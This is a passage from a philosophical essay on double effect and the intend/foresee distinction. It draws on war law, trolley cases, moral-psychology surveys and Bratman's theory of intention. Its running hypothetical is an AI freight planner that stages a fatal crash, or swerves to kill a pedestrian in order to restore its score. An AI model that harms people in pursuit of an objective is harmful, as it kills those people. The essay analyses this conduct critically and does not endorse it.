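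Suppose a firm employs 5,000 workers on a building programme, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying that no reasonable precaution would reduce. The firm expects 5 deaths. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one worker dies is 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 99.3%. The firm is practically certain to cause a death, yet each worker is in no more danger than the only employee of a one-worker firm facing the same risk. If 5,000 such firms did the work instead, the expected number of deaths would be the same, but no firm would know that its own project would kill anyone. It would be strange to treat the large firm as a killer when we would regard the small firms as merely unlucky.

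The victims' identity can't be all that matters, though, because someone who leaves a bomb in a crowded waiting room is no less guilty for not knowing their names. The bomber puts everyone in the room at very high risk for no benefit to them. Each worker, by contrast, can accept a small risk in return for wages, as people accept the risks of driving. A worker who knew she was going to die would not take the job at any ordinary wage.

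Forecasts can concentrate the risk without changing the number of deaths anyone should expect.

| Forecast for the 5,000 workers | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death | What the builder knows about the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker has a 0.1% risk | 5 | 99.3% | Nothing beyond their being among the 5,000 |
| 50 workers on one scaffold each have a 10% risk, and the others are safe | 5 | 99.5% | They are on the scaffold |
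| 5 named workers will die, and the others are safe | 5 | 100% | Their names |

With the vaguest forecast, the builder is in the same position as the *Restatement*'s landowner. If the forecast identifies the scaffold, the workers on it seem to be a small class in a localised area, so a court could find intent. If it names the five workers, the case is as clear as the motorist's, and a builder who let them start work could not call their deaths a statistical consequence of a large project.

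Most of that change comes from the builder's new ability to prevent the deaths. He can easily keep five people off the site for a day, but he can't build a tower with all 5,000 workers at home. When a forecast identifies the victims, saving them is usually easy, which is enough to explain why ignoring it is so bad. The builder would fail the proportionality test for the same reason, whether or not he intended the deaths.

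The harder case is an agent that can identify its victims but can't reasonably save them. If the freight planner warns one of the 1,000 people who will die in later decades, the warning changes traffic and later events again, and other people die instead. The three considerations in the *Restatement* then conflict. Each of the 1,000 is a particular, identifiable victim, but the time frame is very long and the chain of causes extremely complicated. For human defendants, these considerations have nearly always supported the same conclusion, because people can't see far enough ahead to identify distant victims, so courts have had little reason to decide which consideration matters most.

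A court would be unlikely to hold the planner liable for 1,000 batteries. A judge who wanted to avoid that result would probably stress time and complexity, which would limit the planner's liability by the remoteness of the harm rather than by what the planner aimed at. It is also unclear whether software can intend anything. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin avoid this problem by treating AI programs as risky agents without intentions and proposing objective standards for them.

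### Civilians near a military target

Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions is the written law closest to double effect. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and violence whose primary purpose is to terrorise them. The terror bomber's raid is therefore unlawful however many lives it might save. The tactical bomber's raid comes under article 51(5)(b), which forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

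Article 57 also requires precautions. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify their targets, and choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts that proportionality binds its forces.

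These rules would make little sense if the law treated commanders as intending every death they foresaw as virtually certain. A raid on a munitions factory with one civilian nightwatchman inside would count as an attack on a civilian, and the excessiveness test would apply only where civilians had some chance of escaping. The law of war therefore depends on the narrow sense of intention that English judges gave up for murder.

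The Protocol's test still differs from double effect. The doctrine requires a grave moral reason for causing the harm, whereas article 51(5)(b) compares civilian harm with military advantage, in the same way for both sides. An army fighting an unjust war of conquest can therefore pass the Protocol's test. It is hard to see how that army's reasons could justify killing anyone under double effect's own proportionality test.

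Commanders also can't escape the test by failing to consider the likely harm. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. This standard rules out hindsight, but a commander with better information may have to consider more harm. Criminal liability at the International Criminal Court is narrower because it requires knowledge that the harm will be clearly excessive.

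### Deaths after the power station is hit

Suppose a missile destroys a power station that supplies both an air-defence network and a city. The explosion kills three workers. Over the next two days, patients die when a hospital's generators run out of fuel, and over the next few months more people die because the city can't pump or treat its water. Lawyers call these later harms *reverberating* effects, and they disagree about how many of them should count in the proportionality assessment.

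Bombing a power system can kill far more people through the loss of electricity than through the blast. Coalition aircraft badly damaged Iraq's electricity system in the 1991 Gulf War. Alberto Ascherio and colleagues estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (1992) that more than 46,900 additional children had died between January and August 1991. Their survey could not separate deaths caused by lost electricity from those caused by sanctions, the uprisings and the rest of the war. A commander trying to predict the deaths from lost electricity would have faced a similar difficulty.

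Isabella Robinson and Ellen Nohle argued in a 2016 article on explosive weapons in populated areas that attackers must count reverberating effects that they can reasonably foresee. The wording of article 51(5)(b) supports their argument, because it requires the advantage to be concrete and direct but puts no such restriction on the harm. The drafters apparently knew how to exclude remote effects and did so only for the advantage.

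The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* takes a narrower view, under which attackers need not consider remote harms. They should count civilians who would die very soon after an attack on a power plant because a connected hospital lost power, but not harms such as the loss of jobs when a tank factory is destroyed. The deaths that matter most, those from dirty water months later, fall between these examples. In 2022 more than 80 states, including the United States, endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons that commits them to take reasonably foreseeable indirect effects into account. The declaration is not a treaty and does not specify how far ahead planners must look.

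There are two reasons for leaving out the later deaths. Nobody could have predicted them with any confidence, and they depend on other people's choices, such as whether the defending government sends fuel to the hospital or keeps it for its tanks. Better forecasting removes only the first reason, as it does for the freight planner's distant victims. The second reason is weaker here than it looks, because an attacker who knows that the government will keep the fuel can hardly plan as if the hospital will get it.

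### Better forecasts for commanders

In a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, the International Committee of the Red Cross suggested that decision-support software could help attackers protect civilians by collecting and analysing information faster and more widely, but warned that relying too heavily on it could produce worse decisions. Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo (2025) worry that when militaries use AI decision-support systems for targeting, speed and people's tendency to trust a machine's output will weaken the human judgment that the law requires, in which case a commander might understand fewer predictions despite having more of them.

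But if the predictions are good, the tribunal's standard implies that commanders must use them. Suppose planners expect an attack on the power station to kill 3 civilians, which would not be excessive. A reliable model of the city's electricity and water systems then predicts another 120 deaths within a month. Unless those deaths are too remote to count, an attack that was lawful under the old forecast may be unlawful under the new one.

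The law is less clear on whether an army without such a model must get one. States generally take "feasible" precautions to mean those practicable in the circumstances, including the military circumstances, so a poor army with little time has a better excuse than a rich one with months to prepare. But an army that already uses software to find targets would struggle to argue that it couldn't use similar software to identify the hospitals that depend on them.

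Longer forecasts also affect the two sides of the military comparison unequally. The freight planner could set 1,000 later rescues against its 1,000 later deaths, but a commander who foresees that destroying the power station will save civilian lives decades from now can't count them as concrete and direct military advantage. If every foreseeable civilian death counts, the harm counted grows as forecasts improve while the advantage stays much the same, and fewer attacks will pass the test. Military lawyers who want to avoid that result have to defend a limit based on remoteness, because the commander's aim helps determine whether the attack is directed at a military target, not which foreseen deaths count.

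## Where the line between means and side effect falls

The law of war lets commanders expect civilian deaths but not aim at them, so applying it requires telling which deaths a commander aims at. This is harder than the example of the two bombers suggests, because a clever terror bomber could deny that he needs anyone to die, and it is hard to show that he is wrong.

### The man stuck in the cave

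Philippa Foot raised this closeness problem in 1967 with a story that Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) quote in *Quinn on Double Effect*. A party of cavers lets a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the exit. Floodwater is rising inside the cave, and the cavers have a stick of dynamite. Foot imagines them saying that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She thought defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would have trouble explaining where the line falls.

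The excuse is ridiculous, yet it passes a common test for intention. Under this test, an agent intends a harm only if the agent would have a reason not to go ahead if that harm alone did not occur. *Failures of Just War Theory* (Kamm, 2004) describes the test, which resembles Bennett's question to the two pilots. The cavers would have no such reason, because if the man somehow survived the explosion, they would still get out, and they would be glad he had lived.

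Bennett's terror bomber can say something similar. He wants the enemy government to surrender, and the civilians need only seem dead until the war ends for his plan to work. Likewise, a surgeon who cuts up a healthy man to save five patients needs the man's organs, not his death, and would be happy for him to survive without them.

Alexander Pruss adds a stranger case in *Plans and their Accomplishment*. An eccentric magnate promises to save a million lives through famine relief if you sneak into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. You see the zookeeper first, shoot him, and tell the court that you intended to kill a mammal and that it made no difference to you that this one was human.

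The freight planner has an excuse too. Suppose Plan B, the staged crash, works because the police close a road to ordinary traffic after a fatal crash but let medical lorries through. The planner only needs the police to believe, until the lorries have passed, that the people in the cars are dead.

### Too strict and too loose

If agents intend only what their goals strictly require, almost no killers intend their victim's death except those who want it for its own sake. McMahan (1994) argues in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the traditional doctrine would then permit almost anything.

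Some defenders nevertheless prefer a strict reading. Moschella relies on one in claiming that someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley need not intend his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Lawrence Masek, who would read intentions as narrowly as possible and separately distinguish side effects that motivate an agent from those that don't.

A strict reading also protects self-defence, the case the doctrine began with. McMahan imagines someone whose only defence against a murderous attacker is to fire a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that the defender intends to stop the attacker and only foresees his death. But burning a man to death seems about as close to killing him as blowing him up does, so a rule that counts the cavers as intending to kill may well count the defender as intending to kill too.

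The obvious loose reading, that agents intend whatever they know their means will certainly cause, is too broad. It counts the cavers, the surgeon and the terror bomber as intending harm, but it also counts the tactical bomber, who is just as certain that civilians will die. Fischer and colleagues open their article with a Talmudic saying in the spirit of this reading, that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death.

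On the loose reading, more harms count as intended as foresight improves. A planner that foresees all 1,002 deaths under Plan A with certainty would intend every one of them, and double effect would become Sidgwick's view. If the doctrine is to limit what a far-sighted agent answers for, the line has to depend on something other than how sure the agent is.

### Causing a death and constituting one

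FitzPatrick (2006) argues in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* that the terror bomber's excuse, that he intends only to make the civilians look dead, is partly confused. The bomber has no knock-out bombs and can't arrange miracles, so he plans to make them look dead by killing them. Killing them is a means in his actual plan, even though a miracle could have given him the same result without any deaths.

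The bomber can fall back on a more modest claim, that he intends only for the bombs to hit people, and that they look dead because they have been hit. The cavers could make a similar claim from the start, since they do not blow the man up *by* killing him.

FitzPatrick answers this version by distinguishing between causing something and constituting it. Diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track causes the death of the man standing there. But when dynamite blows a man to bits, his being blown to bits constitutes his being killed rather than causing it, and the dynamite causes both. Agents who know this can't aim at blowing him to bits without aiming at killing him, just as nobody can aim at a spot on a target without aiming at the target.

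Bennett had already rejected some simpler criteria. One counts a harm as intended if the agent's means and the harming are the same act, as blowing a man up and killing him are. But diverting the trolley and killing the man on the side track are arguably the same act too, so his death would also count as intended. Another requires the means to logically entail the harm, which would leave out a doctor who crushes a fetus's skull, because a crushed skull does not logically entail death. FitzPatrick avoids the first problem by comparing states of affairs (the trolley's being diverted, the man's being killed) instead of acts, and the second by not requiring logical entailment.

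Better forecasts don't move his line between means and side effects. The 1,000 later deaths result from rerouting the lorries, and they remain side effects however clearly the planner foresees them. But the two deaths in Plan B count as intended if the victims die as the cars crumple.

The answer changes if the victims die in hospital the next day. FitzPatrick describes a woman who cuts an attacker with a knife to distract him while she escapes. He bleeds to death a day later. She intended the cut, but the death is a separate event that she only foresaw. By the same reasoning, a planner could turn Plan B's deaths into side effects by choosing a crash that looks fatal but kills slowly. FitzPatrick could still condemn the crash, since he thinks foreseen harms need justifying too. But it is hard to believe that the victims have a weaker complaint because they died more slowly.

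Nye objects that a trolley hitting a man can't constitute his death, because he might die hours later in another place. He also doubts that the violent impact matters much apart from the death. Nye thinks that if you could anaesthetise the man, let the trolley hit him and then reassemble him so well that he noticed nothing, you would be *required* to do it to save the five.

Plan A is also hard to classify. FitzPatrick considers a pilot who bombs a whole district flat to kill one militant. He argues that flattening an area constitutes destroying the people in it, much as erasing a computer file erases the text. So the pilot can't call the civilian deaths a side effect, even though they are no use to him. Pulling a plank from under someone's feet, however, only causes the fall. A lorry hitting a pedestrian is probably more like pulling the plank. But a convoy forcing its way through a packed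 street looks more like the bombing, even though the planner's aims are the same.

FitzPatrick accepts that there are grey areas and replies that dusk does not stop us telling day from night. This is a fair answer for classifying the standard examples, but it is less reassuring when a planner can search thousands of possible crashes for one in which the harm counts as a side effect.

### Using people in ways that harm them

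Quinn distinguished direct from indirect agency to avoid the closeness problem. A direct agent need not intend the harm itself, only the victim's involvement in something that leads to it. The terror bomber wants his bombs to hit civilians, the cavers want to blow the man up, and the surgeon wants to cut someone open. All of them are direct agents, even though the deaths themselves don't serve their purposes.

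This works well for the freight plans. Plan B works only if there are people in the crash, and the crash kills them, whether at once or a day later. Plan A doesn't depend on the pedestrians being there.

Quinn's version of double effect can't explain some of the cases that made the doctrine attractive. Its defenders often cite a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades, and say that he only foresees his own death. On Quinn's version, the soldier uses his own body in a way that kills him, so his agency is direct. Kagan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, imagines someone else shoving the soldier onto the grenade. We would certainly say that this person intended the harm to the soldier as a means, so Kagan thinks we should say the same when the soldier jumps. Almost nobody concludes that the soldier acts wrongly, but if he intends the harm, the distinction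 between means and side effects can't be what makes his act permissible.

Quinn can reply that direct agency counts against an act only if the act would infringe someone's rights anyway, and a volunteer infringes nobody's rights. This reply gives the right verdict on the soldier, but it explains the verdict by the soldier's consent rather than by the distinction between means and side effect.

McMahan argues that Quinn's restriction to rights is too permissive. A passer-by finds an accident victim who will die without first aid. Helping him would expose her to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal infection, a risk she is willing to take. Then she notices his organ donor card and lets him die so that two of her friends can have his organs. If he had no right to her help at that risk, then on Quinn's version there is nothing specially wrong with what she did.

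McMahan therefore drops the restriction. On his version, there is a special objection to intending an effect on people that the agent believes will be enough, in the circumstances, to cause them serious harm or make such harm highly probable. "Nullifiers" such as the victim's consent, guilt, or duty to take part (as with jury service) can cancel the objection.

A case from Fischer and colleagues is a problem for both versions. Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he sends Sam to a coffeehouse with a false story about the music there. He knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and that one of them will kill Sam. Jack behaves appallingly, but Sam's death looks like a side effect, since Jack only needs him out of the library. Yet Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes, and Sam died as a result, so Jack is a direct agent on Quinn's definition.

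Human beings are rarely in Jack's position, but a far-sighted planner would be in it constantly. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 people who will die in later decades are drivers and loaders whom the planner sends to work that morning. It needs them to turn up, and their arrival starts the chain of events that eventually kills them. They agreed to the work, but nobody warned them of the danger, so they have not clearly consented to the risk. Their deaths then seem to count as direct harm, although the planner has no use for the deaths.

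Quinn could require the harm to come from the same feature of the victims' involvement that serves the agent's purpose. The drivers' deaths would then count as indirect. But Fischer and colleagues point out that the terror bomber's killings would again count as indirect too, because the feature that serves his purpose is that the civilians look dead, which does not harm them.

The choice of criterion makes an enormous difference to how many deaths count as intended, or as morally equivalent to intended:

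| Criterion | Plan A (1,002 deaths) | Plan B (1,002 deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the goal strictly requires | 0 | 0 |
| Everything the agent knows its means will cause | 1,002 | 1,002 |
| What the means constitutes (FitzPatrick) | 0, if hitting a pedestrian only causes the death | 2, or 0 if the victims die later |
| Harmful involvement (Quinn, McMahan) | 40 | 42 |

### Whether to give up looking for a line

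In "So Close, Yet So Far" (2015), Nelkin and Rickless reject several proposed solutions. They think the problem is probably intractable, because someone can always describe an agent's intention finely enough to leave the harm out. They also reject Nagel's idea that people should not aim at evil, which they think is the rationale that best fits the traditional doctrine. They instead recommend a principle like Quinn's, which does not mention intended harm. Their principle rules out Plan B without a theory of closeness, but it probably has the same trouble with the 40 workers.

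Joshua Stuchlik argues in *Intention and Wrongdoing* (2021) that philosophers have exaggerated the closeness problem and that double effect needs no criterion of closeness. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* combines two versions of the objection into a dilemma and argues that it remains unsolved.

Nye gives a reason to keep trying to solve the closeness problem. Suppose a man called Alastair is creeping up on a stranger to push him in front of a trolley and save five people. You could shout a warning. If morality only forbade *doing* harm, you could keep quiet and let Alastair push him. Nye thinks this would still be wrong, and just as wrong if Alastair were a robot or a giant robot vacuum cleaner, because you would be saving the five by letting the stranger be killed. Anyone who agrees needs to explain what it is to use a person harmfully as a means, which raises the closeness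 problem.

### The looped track

The trolley cases seem at first to support double effect. In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Many people would divert the trolley but not push the man. Double effect offers an explanation, since the death is a side effect in the first case and part of the means in the second.

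Thomson's *loop* case, the one that troubled Scanlon, spoils this. Because the side track curves back to the five, you need the trolley to hit the man, just as you do on the footbridge. Thomson thought that an extra bit of track could not make it wrong to divert the trolley, and concluded that double effect must go. (In 2008 she changed her mind about the original case and argued that a bystander should not divert the trolley there either.)

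Kamm tried to save something like double effect with her Doctrine of Triple Effect, which Liao (2008) examines in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*. Kamm distinguishes doing something *because* it will have an effect from doing it *in order to* bring the effect about. Suppose you give a party to have fun. It will leave a mess, and you would not give it if you had to clean up alone, but you expect your guests to feel indebted and help. You give the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way. Asking whether you would have acted without an effect is therefore not enough to show whether you intended it, since you would not have given the party without the indebtedness you did not intend.

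Kamm describes the loop case in the same way. You divert the trolley to stop it hitting the five from the front. This creates a new threat, because the trolley could now loop around and hit them from behind, but its collision with the man on the loop happens to stop it. You act because the trolley will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. If it were going to jump over him, you need not be willing to give it an extra push to make it hit him, and you could consistently try to drag him off the track.

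Liao finds this unconvincing because the five would be just as dead if the trolley hit them from behind, so it is implausible that you aim only to protect them from the front. He also denies that intending something requires being willing to try again. Suppose your mortal enemy asks you to pass the nuts at a party, not knowing that they contain something he is fatally allergic to. When you pass them, you intend to kill him, even though you would do nothing further if he changed his mind.

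Even if Kamm's distinction is real, it may not matter morally. Liao imagines inviting a rich friend to an expensive restaurant because you expect him to insist on paying. You want his company and aren't having dinner in order to get his money, but you are still taking advantage of him.

Triple effect does not excuse Plan B, because the planner stages the crash in order to clear the road. It could excuse a looped version of Plan A. In this version, a traffic jam would block the lorries at the far end of the street, but the police will hold the traffic back once the first lorry has killed the two pedestrians. The planner chooses the street because it is the shortest route, and would choose another if the pedestrians were going to jump clear. On Kamm's account, the planner apparently acts because they will die, but not in order to kill them. This is a very weak excuse, because the plan fails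 if they survive.

A far-sighted agent would often face choices like this. If its plan has thousands of effects, some of the deaths it causes will probably remove obstacles to some of the benefits, and the agent will know which deaths do this.

Kamm also thinks an agent may sometimes use someone as a means if that person would otherwise have died as a side effect. Suppose a permissible raid would kill Joe and Jim as a side effect, and you could achieve the same good by killing Joe as a means and sparing Jim. She thinks you may, partly because Joe is no worse off and Jim is much better off. So if Plan A is permissible, it seems the planner may instead stage a crash that kills just one of the two pedestrians Plan A would have killed. Human planners can seldom use this exception, because they rarely know exactly who would have died. A far-sighted planner would know, so it could permissibly use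 many more people.

### How people judge the trolley cases

Edmond Awad and colleagues published the largest study of these cases in 2020. About 70,000 people in 42 countries, answering in ten languages, judged whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five in the switch, loop and footbridge cases. Overall, 81% accepted the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country, although the percentages varied a good deal.

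Older surveys found the same order but much bigger gaps. In *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, Otsuka (2008) cites Marc Hauser's online Moral Sense Test, in which about 90% of people allowed diverting the trolley, roughly half allowed it in the loop case, and only about 10% allowed pushing the man. Otsuka notes that most moral philosophers who had given an opinion on the loop case thought diverting the trolley was permissible, so they approved of it more often than the public did.

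The loop case helps measure how much the distinction between means and side effects influences people's judgments. As in the switch case, nobody has to push anyone, but now the trolley must hit the man for the plan to work. Approval is 9 percentage points lower in the loop case than in the switch case in Awad's study, and about 40 points lower in Hauser's. In the footbridge case, it falls by a further 21 points in Awad's study and about 40 in Hauser's, although the man's body stops the trolley in both the loop and footbridge cases. So double effect explains at most half of the difference in approval between the switch and footbridge cases. The rest must come from something else, such as the physical push.

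Some researchers think that people apply a version of double effect without realising it. In *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis*, Simon Fitzpatrick points out that these researchers have said surprisingly little about how the mind represents the difference between an intended and a foreseen effect. Psychologists therefore face the closeness problem too.

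Language models can reproduce part of the human pattern. Jan-Philipp Fränken and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate 50 moral dilemmas, each in eight versions. The versions varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to act. Like the human participants, GPT-4 and Claude 2 judged the harm less permissible and more intentional when it was a means than when it was a side effect. Whether the agent acted or failed to act made no clear difference.

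Both models are several generations old, so the study is weak evidence about current systems. It also tested how models judge characters in stories, and a model could classify every story correctly and still stage the crash when planning deliveries. Detecting what the model itself aims at requires a test more like the causal one that Ward and colleagues proposed.

### Knobe's chairman

Joshua Knobe published an experiment in 2003 that seems to threaten the whole distinction. He approached 78 people in a Manhattan park and gave each person one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as possible. The other story is the same except that the programme will *help* the environment.

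In one experiment, people read one of two stories about a company chairman who starts a program only to make a profit. He is told that it will also harm the environment in one story, or help it in the other, and says he doesn't care about that effect. Of those who read the first story, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. His attitude is the same in both stories, so the difference seems to come from people's disapproval of the harm.

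If people call a harm intentional because they disapprove of it, its being intentional can't explain their disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the trolley problem. Suppose someone diverts the trolley from the main track, where there is a rare wildflower, to a side track, where there is a workman. Many people may feel that this person intended the workman's death, although they would call the same death a side effect if the diversion saved five people. But in both cases the trolley would miss whatever was on the main track even if the workman jumped clear, and the difference is how good the reason for diverting it was.

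The chairman's case is not much of a problem for double effect. His profits do not depend on harming the environment, so the harm is a side effect on every reading except the one that treats all effects the agent is certain of as intended. People who call the harm intentional may simply be using the word broadly, as Sidgwick did. When Knobe later asked people whether it had been the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment, most said no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites an explanation by Richard Holton that does not treat the answers as a bias. Holton argues that a person violates a norm intentionally if they violate it knowingly, but complies with one intentionally only if they are trying to comply. If Holton is right, the chairman intentionally violates a norm against harming the environment because he does so knowingly.

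Knobe's result weakens arguments that treat people's use of the word "intentional" as independent evidence for the doctrine. It does not show that needing a death is the same as merely expecting one, because someone can check whether Plan A would still work if the street were empty without first deciding whether Plan A is wrong.

It is more damaging in closeness cases, where someone has to judge whether a death is "too close" to the means. Someone who already thinks the cavers are murderers will find the man's death very close to the explosion, while someone who approves of self-defence may find a death by flame-thrower clearly separate from the means. Chappell's proposal to rely on our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing something is especially vulnerable, because Knobe's experiment suggests that moral disapproval is already part of that understanding. People who thought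 the medical supplies were not worth two lives might well say that the planner killed the pedestrians in Plan A intentionally, even after learning that their deaths were of no use to it.

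## What an agent intends when it foresees everything

The agents in most of the examples so far settle on a goal and then look for means. A planner with good enough forecasts could instead generate thousands of complete futures, each including every delivery and every death, score them and pick the best. It would then have picked the deaths along with the deliveries, and it isn't obvious why it should intend the deliveries but not the deaths.

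### The package deal

The American philosopher Michael Bratman found the same difficulty in ordinary human choices. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he discusses the two bombers and calls this difficulty the problem of the package deal. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* quotes him explaining that his main interest is the "commonsense psychology" behind the distinction. He wasn't trying to settle whether the terror bomber acts worse.

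Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, presents the problem as three claims that are plausible separately but can't all be true:

1. A fully rational person can foresee an important side effect without intending it.
2. A rational person who considers a side effect while deciding on an action decides on the side effect too.
3. People intend to do whatever they decide to do.

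Suppose the tactical bomber has thought hard about the civilians. The second claim implies that he decides to kill them when he decides to fly the raid, and the third implies that he therefore intends to kill them. But that contradicts the first claim, and if the first claim is false, double effect can excuse only people who are thoughtless or irrational.

Bratman defends the second claim as a matter of "clear-headedness and intellectual honesty", though it may look like the one to give up. Someone who considers a plan's downsides one at a time, and sets each aside, may never consider them together. Rozeboom describes a father who can't both collect his child from school and get to a job interview. He decides to go to the interview and treats leaving the child at school as something he merely predicts. Rozeboom thinks the father hasn't fully made up his mind, because he has not become willing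 to leave the child there.

Gilbert Harman gave up the second claim. As Rozeboom reports, he argued that decisions should cover only ends and means, because people save mental effort by keeping track of side effects only in their beliefs. This is a reasonable point about human beings, but it has little force for a planner that has already worked out every death in order to score it.

### Choosing without intending

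Bratman instead rejects the third claim. He argues that people choose whole scenarios but need not intend everything in them. In *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, Roughley similarly distinguishes between intending a result and accepting it.

For Bratman, intending differs from choosing because of what it leads people to do next. Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, illustrates Bratman's three marks of intention with Ben, whom a billionaire pays $3 million to fill a house with poisonous gas. Ben learns that a family is inside and keeps pumping, although he doesn't want them to die and his pay doesn't depend on their deaths.

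- An intention sets a further problem of means. Ben has to work out how to fill the house, but he doesn't have to work out how to make sure the family dies.
- An intention rules out conflicting plans. Ben can't do anything that would stop the house filling with gas, but he need not avoid doing something just because the family would survive it.
- The agent tries to bring the intended result about, and tracks and corrects its progress. If the gas leaks out, Ben will pump more in. If the family escapes through a window, he will do nothing about it.

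So Ben doesn't intend the deaths. He is still plainly a murderer, because $3 million doesn't justify killing a family. *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned these marks of intention into a formal logic for artificial agents.

Bratman also has to explain why an agent doesn't intend some parts of the scenario it chooses. He suggests that people have standing policies, such as a policy against killing innocents, which filter out the parts that conflict with them. Rozeboom objects that a person without any such policy would have no reason to leave anything out, and so would intend the whole scenario. This would have the strange result that the freight planner, if it had a policy against killing, would merely foresee the deaths under Plan A, while an unscrupulous planner that made the same choice would intend all 1,002. Peet doubts that the filter works even for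 people who have the policy. Someone who has a policy against killing and knowingly kills has apparently made an exception to it or broken it, and leaving the killing out of the intention doesn't make the person any more consistent.

Peet's own solution is that people intend one thing *rather than* another. Ben intends to kill the family rather than stop pumping, but he doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live. This account fits a planner that ranks futures, because the planner could intend 1,002 deaths rather than 1,010 without intending 1,002 rather than none. But defenders of double effect would then have to specify which comparison counts, since a terror bomber can't defend himself by saying that he doesn't intend to kill civilians rather than win without killing anyone.

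### A planner that scores complete futures

Bratman's marks don't depend on the filter, so we can apply them to the planner directly. The first mark helps little at the moment of choice, because once the planner has selected a complete future, it has no problems of means left to solve, even for the deliveries. The other two depend on what the planner does if events depart from the forecast.

Suppose one of the two pedestrians in Plan A stops to tie her shoelace, so the lorry will miss her. One kind of planner corrects any departure from the future it chose, as an autopilot brings an aircraft back to its route. It treats her survival as an error and speeds up the lorry. It also refuses every change that would save any of the other 1,001 people. By Bratman's marks of intention, this planner intends all the deaths, although nobody designed it to want any of them.

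A more sensible planner rescores the available futures from the current situation. It finds that the supplies will still arrive and the woman will live, so it lets the lorry drive on. Under Plan B, it would still have to make the kind of correction Nagel described. For this planner, the marks give the results a defender of double effect would expect.

They stop doing so when the planner looks further ahead. Suppose that the woman with the shoelace, if she lives, will fall asleep at the wheel in 20 years' time and kill three people. Her survival now lowers the total by two lives. The planner scores the futures again, sees that a small swerve would restore the higher total, and swerves. Nobody would call that death a side effect. The planner was disposed to do this from the start, so by the third mark it arguably intended her death when it chose Plan A. (It might find a gentler correction,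 such as getting her a lift home on the night in question. But the terror bomber would also prefer a harmless way to break morale, and he still intends the deaths he settles for.)

Deaths of this kind would be common. Suppose one person's survival disturbs later events as much as rerouting the lorries did. Its later effects would usually change the total far more than the one life does, and they would be about as likely to lower the total as to raise it. The planner would then have a reason to preserve nearly half of the 1,002 deaths.

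If a planner chooses by scoring complete futures, its predictions become its reasons for choosing. This undermines the argument that better forecasts would make it foresee more harms without intending more, because that argument assumes the new predictions are not among its reasons.

Rozeboom's own account suggests a way to avoid this. He thinks people give each option an end while they are still considering it. If a woman considers asking for a day off to watch her son march in a parade, watching him is the end she has given the request. The request would also distract her boss from her colleagues' poor work, which she would welcome, but that is not its end. A planner whose only end is a high score has no such narrower end for anything it does. Its designers could give it one, such as delivering the supplies, and let it use its other forecasts only to reject plans that do too much harm.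 They could also add a policy of never steering towards anyone's death. Such a policy would change what the planner does about the woman with the shoelace, not just how its choice is labelled.

### Murphy's success conditions

Even a very good planner can be surprised, and Bratman's third mark relies on that. Theologians have long discussed an agent who can't be surprised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* describes the traditional view that God knows every truth about the past, present and future and can do anything logically possible. Such a God never has to track or correct anything.

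Many believers also think God allows evils for the sake of goods that would be impossible without them. For example, people may need hardship to develop courage and compassion. If so, God apparently intends the hardship as a means.

Murphy (2022), in *God is Not Best-Acting*, restates an argument from his earlier book, *God's Own Ethics*, that God intends no evil at all:

1. Anyone who intends an evil, as an end or as a means, makes its occurrence a *success condition* of the action, so that the action fails at least in part if the evil doesn't occur.
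2. An action that needs an evil in order to succeed is a defective action.
3. A defective action is unfitting for an absolutely perfect being.
4. So God, being absolutely perfect, never intends an evil.

The first step is also used outside theology. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a book chapter on intention in the law, applies much the same test to human beings, and treats whether a side effect occurs as irrelevant to whether an action succeeds. The test suits a far-sighted agent better than tracking does, because we can ask what would count as success even for an agent that never fails. By this test, only Plan B needs deaths to succeed.

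The rest of the argument does not carry over. Murphy thinks the welfare of creatures gives God reasons that would justify helping them but never require him to. He also thinks intending an evil is wrong because it would bring God into too close a relationship with evil. We would not give a crash victim's family that explanation of what was wrong with Plan B.

Murphy also has to deal with natural selection. He accepts that God intended there to be rational animals, and that they came about through a process in which huge numbers of creatures died young. He replies with a distinction, taken from Kamm, between intending an evil and *making use* of it. Suppose you drink another cup of coffee for the taste, although you know it will keep you awake, and you decide to spend the sleepless night on paperwork. You don't intend to stay awake, even though you caused it and have a use for it. In the same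 way, Murphy says, God made use of the early deaths without intending them.

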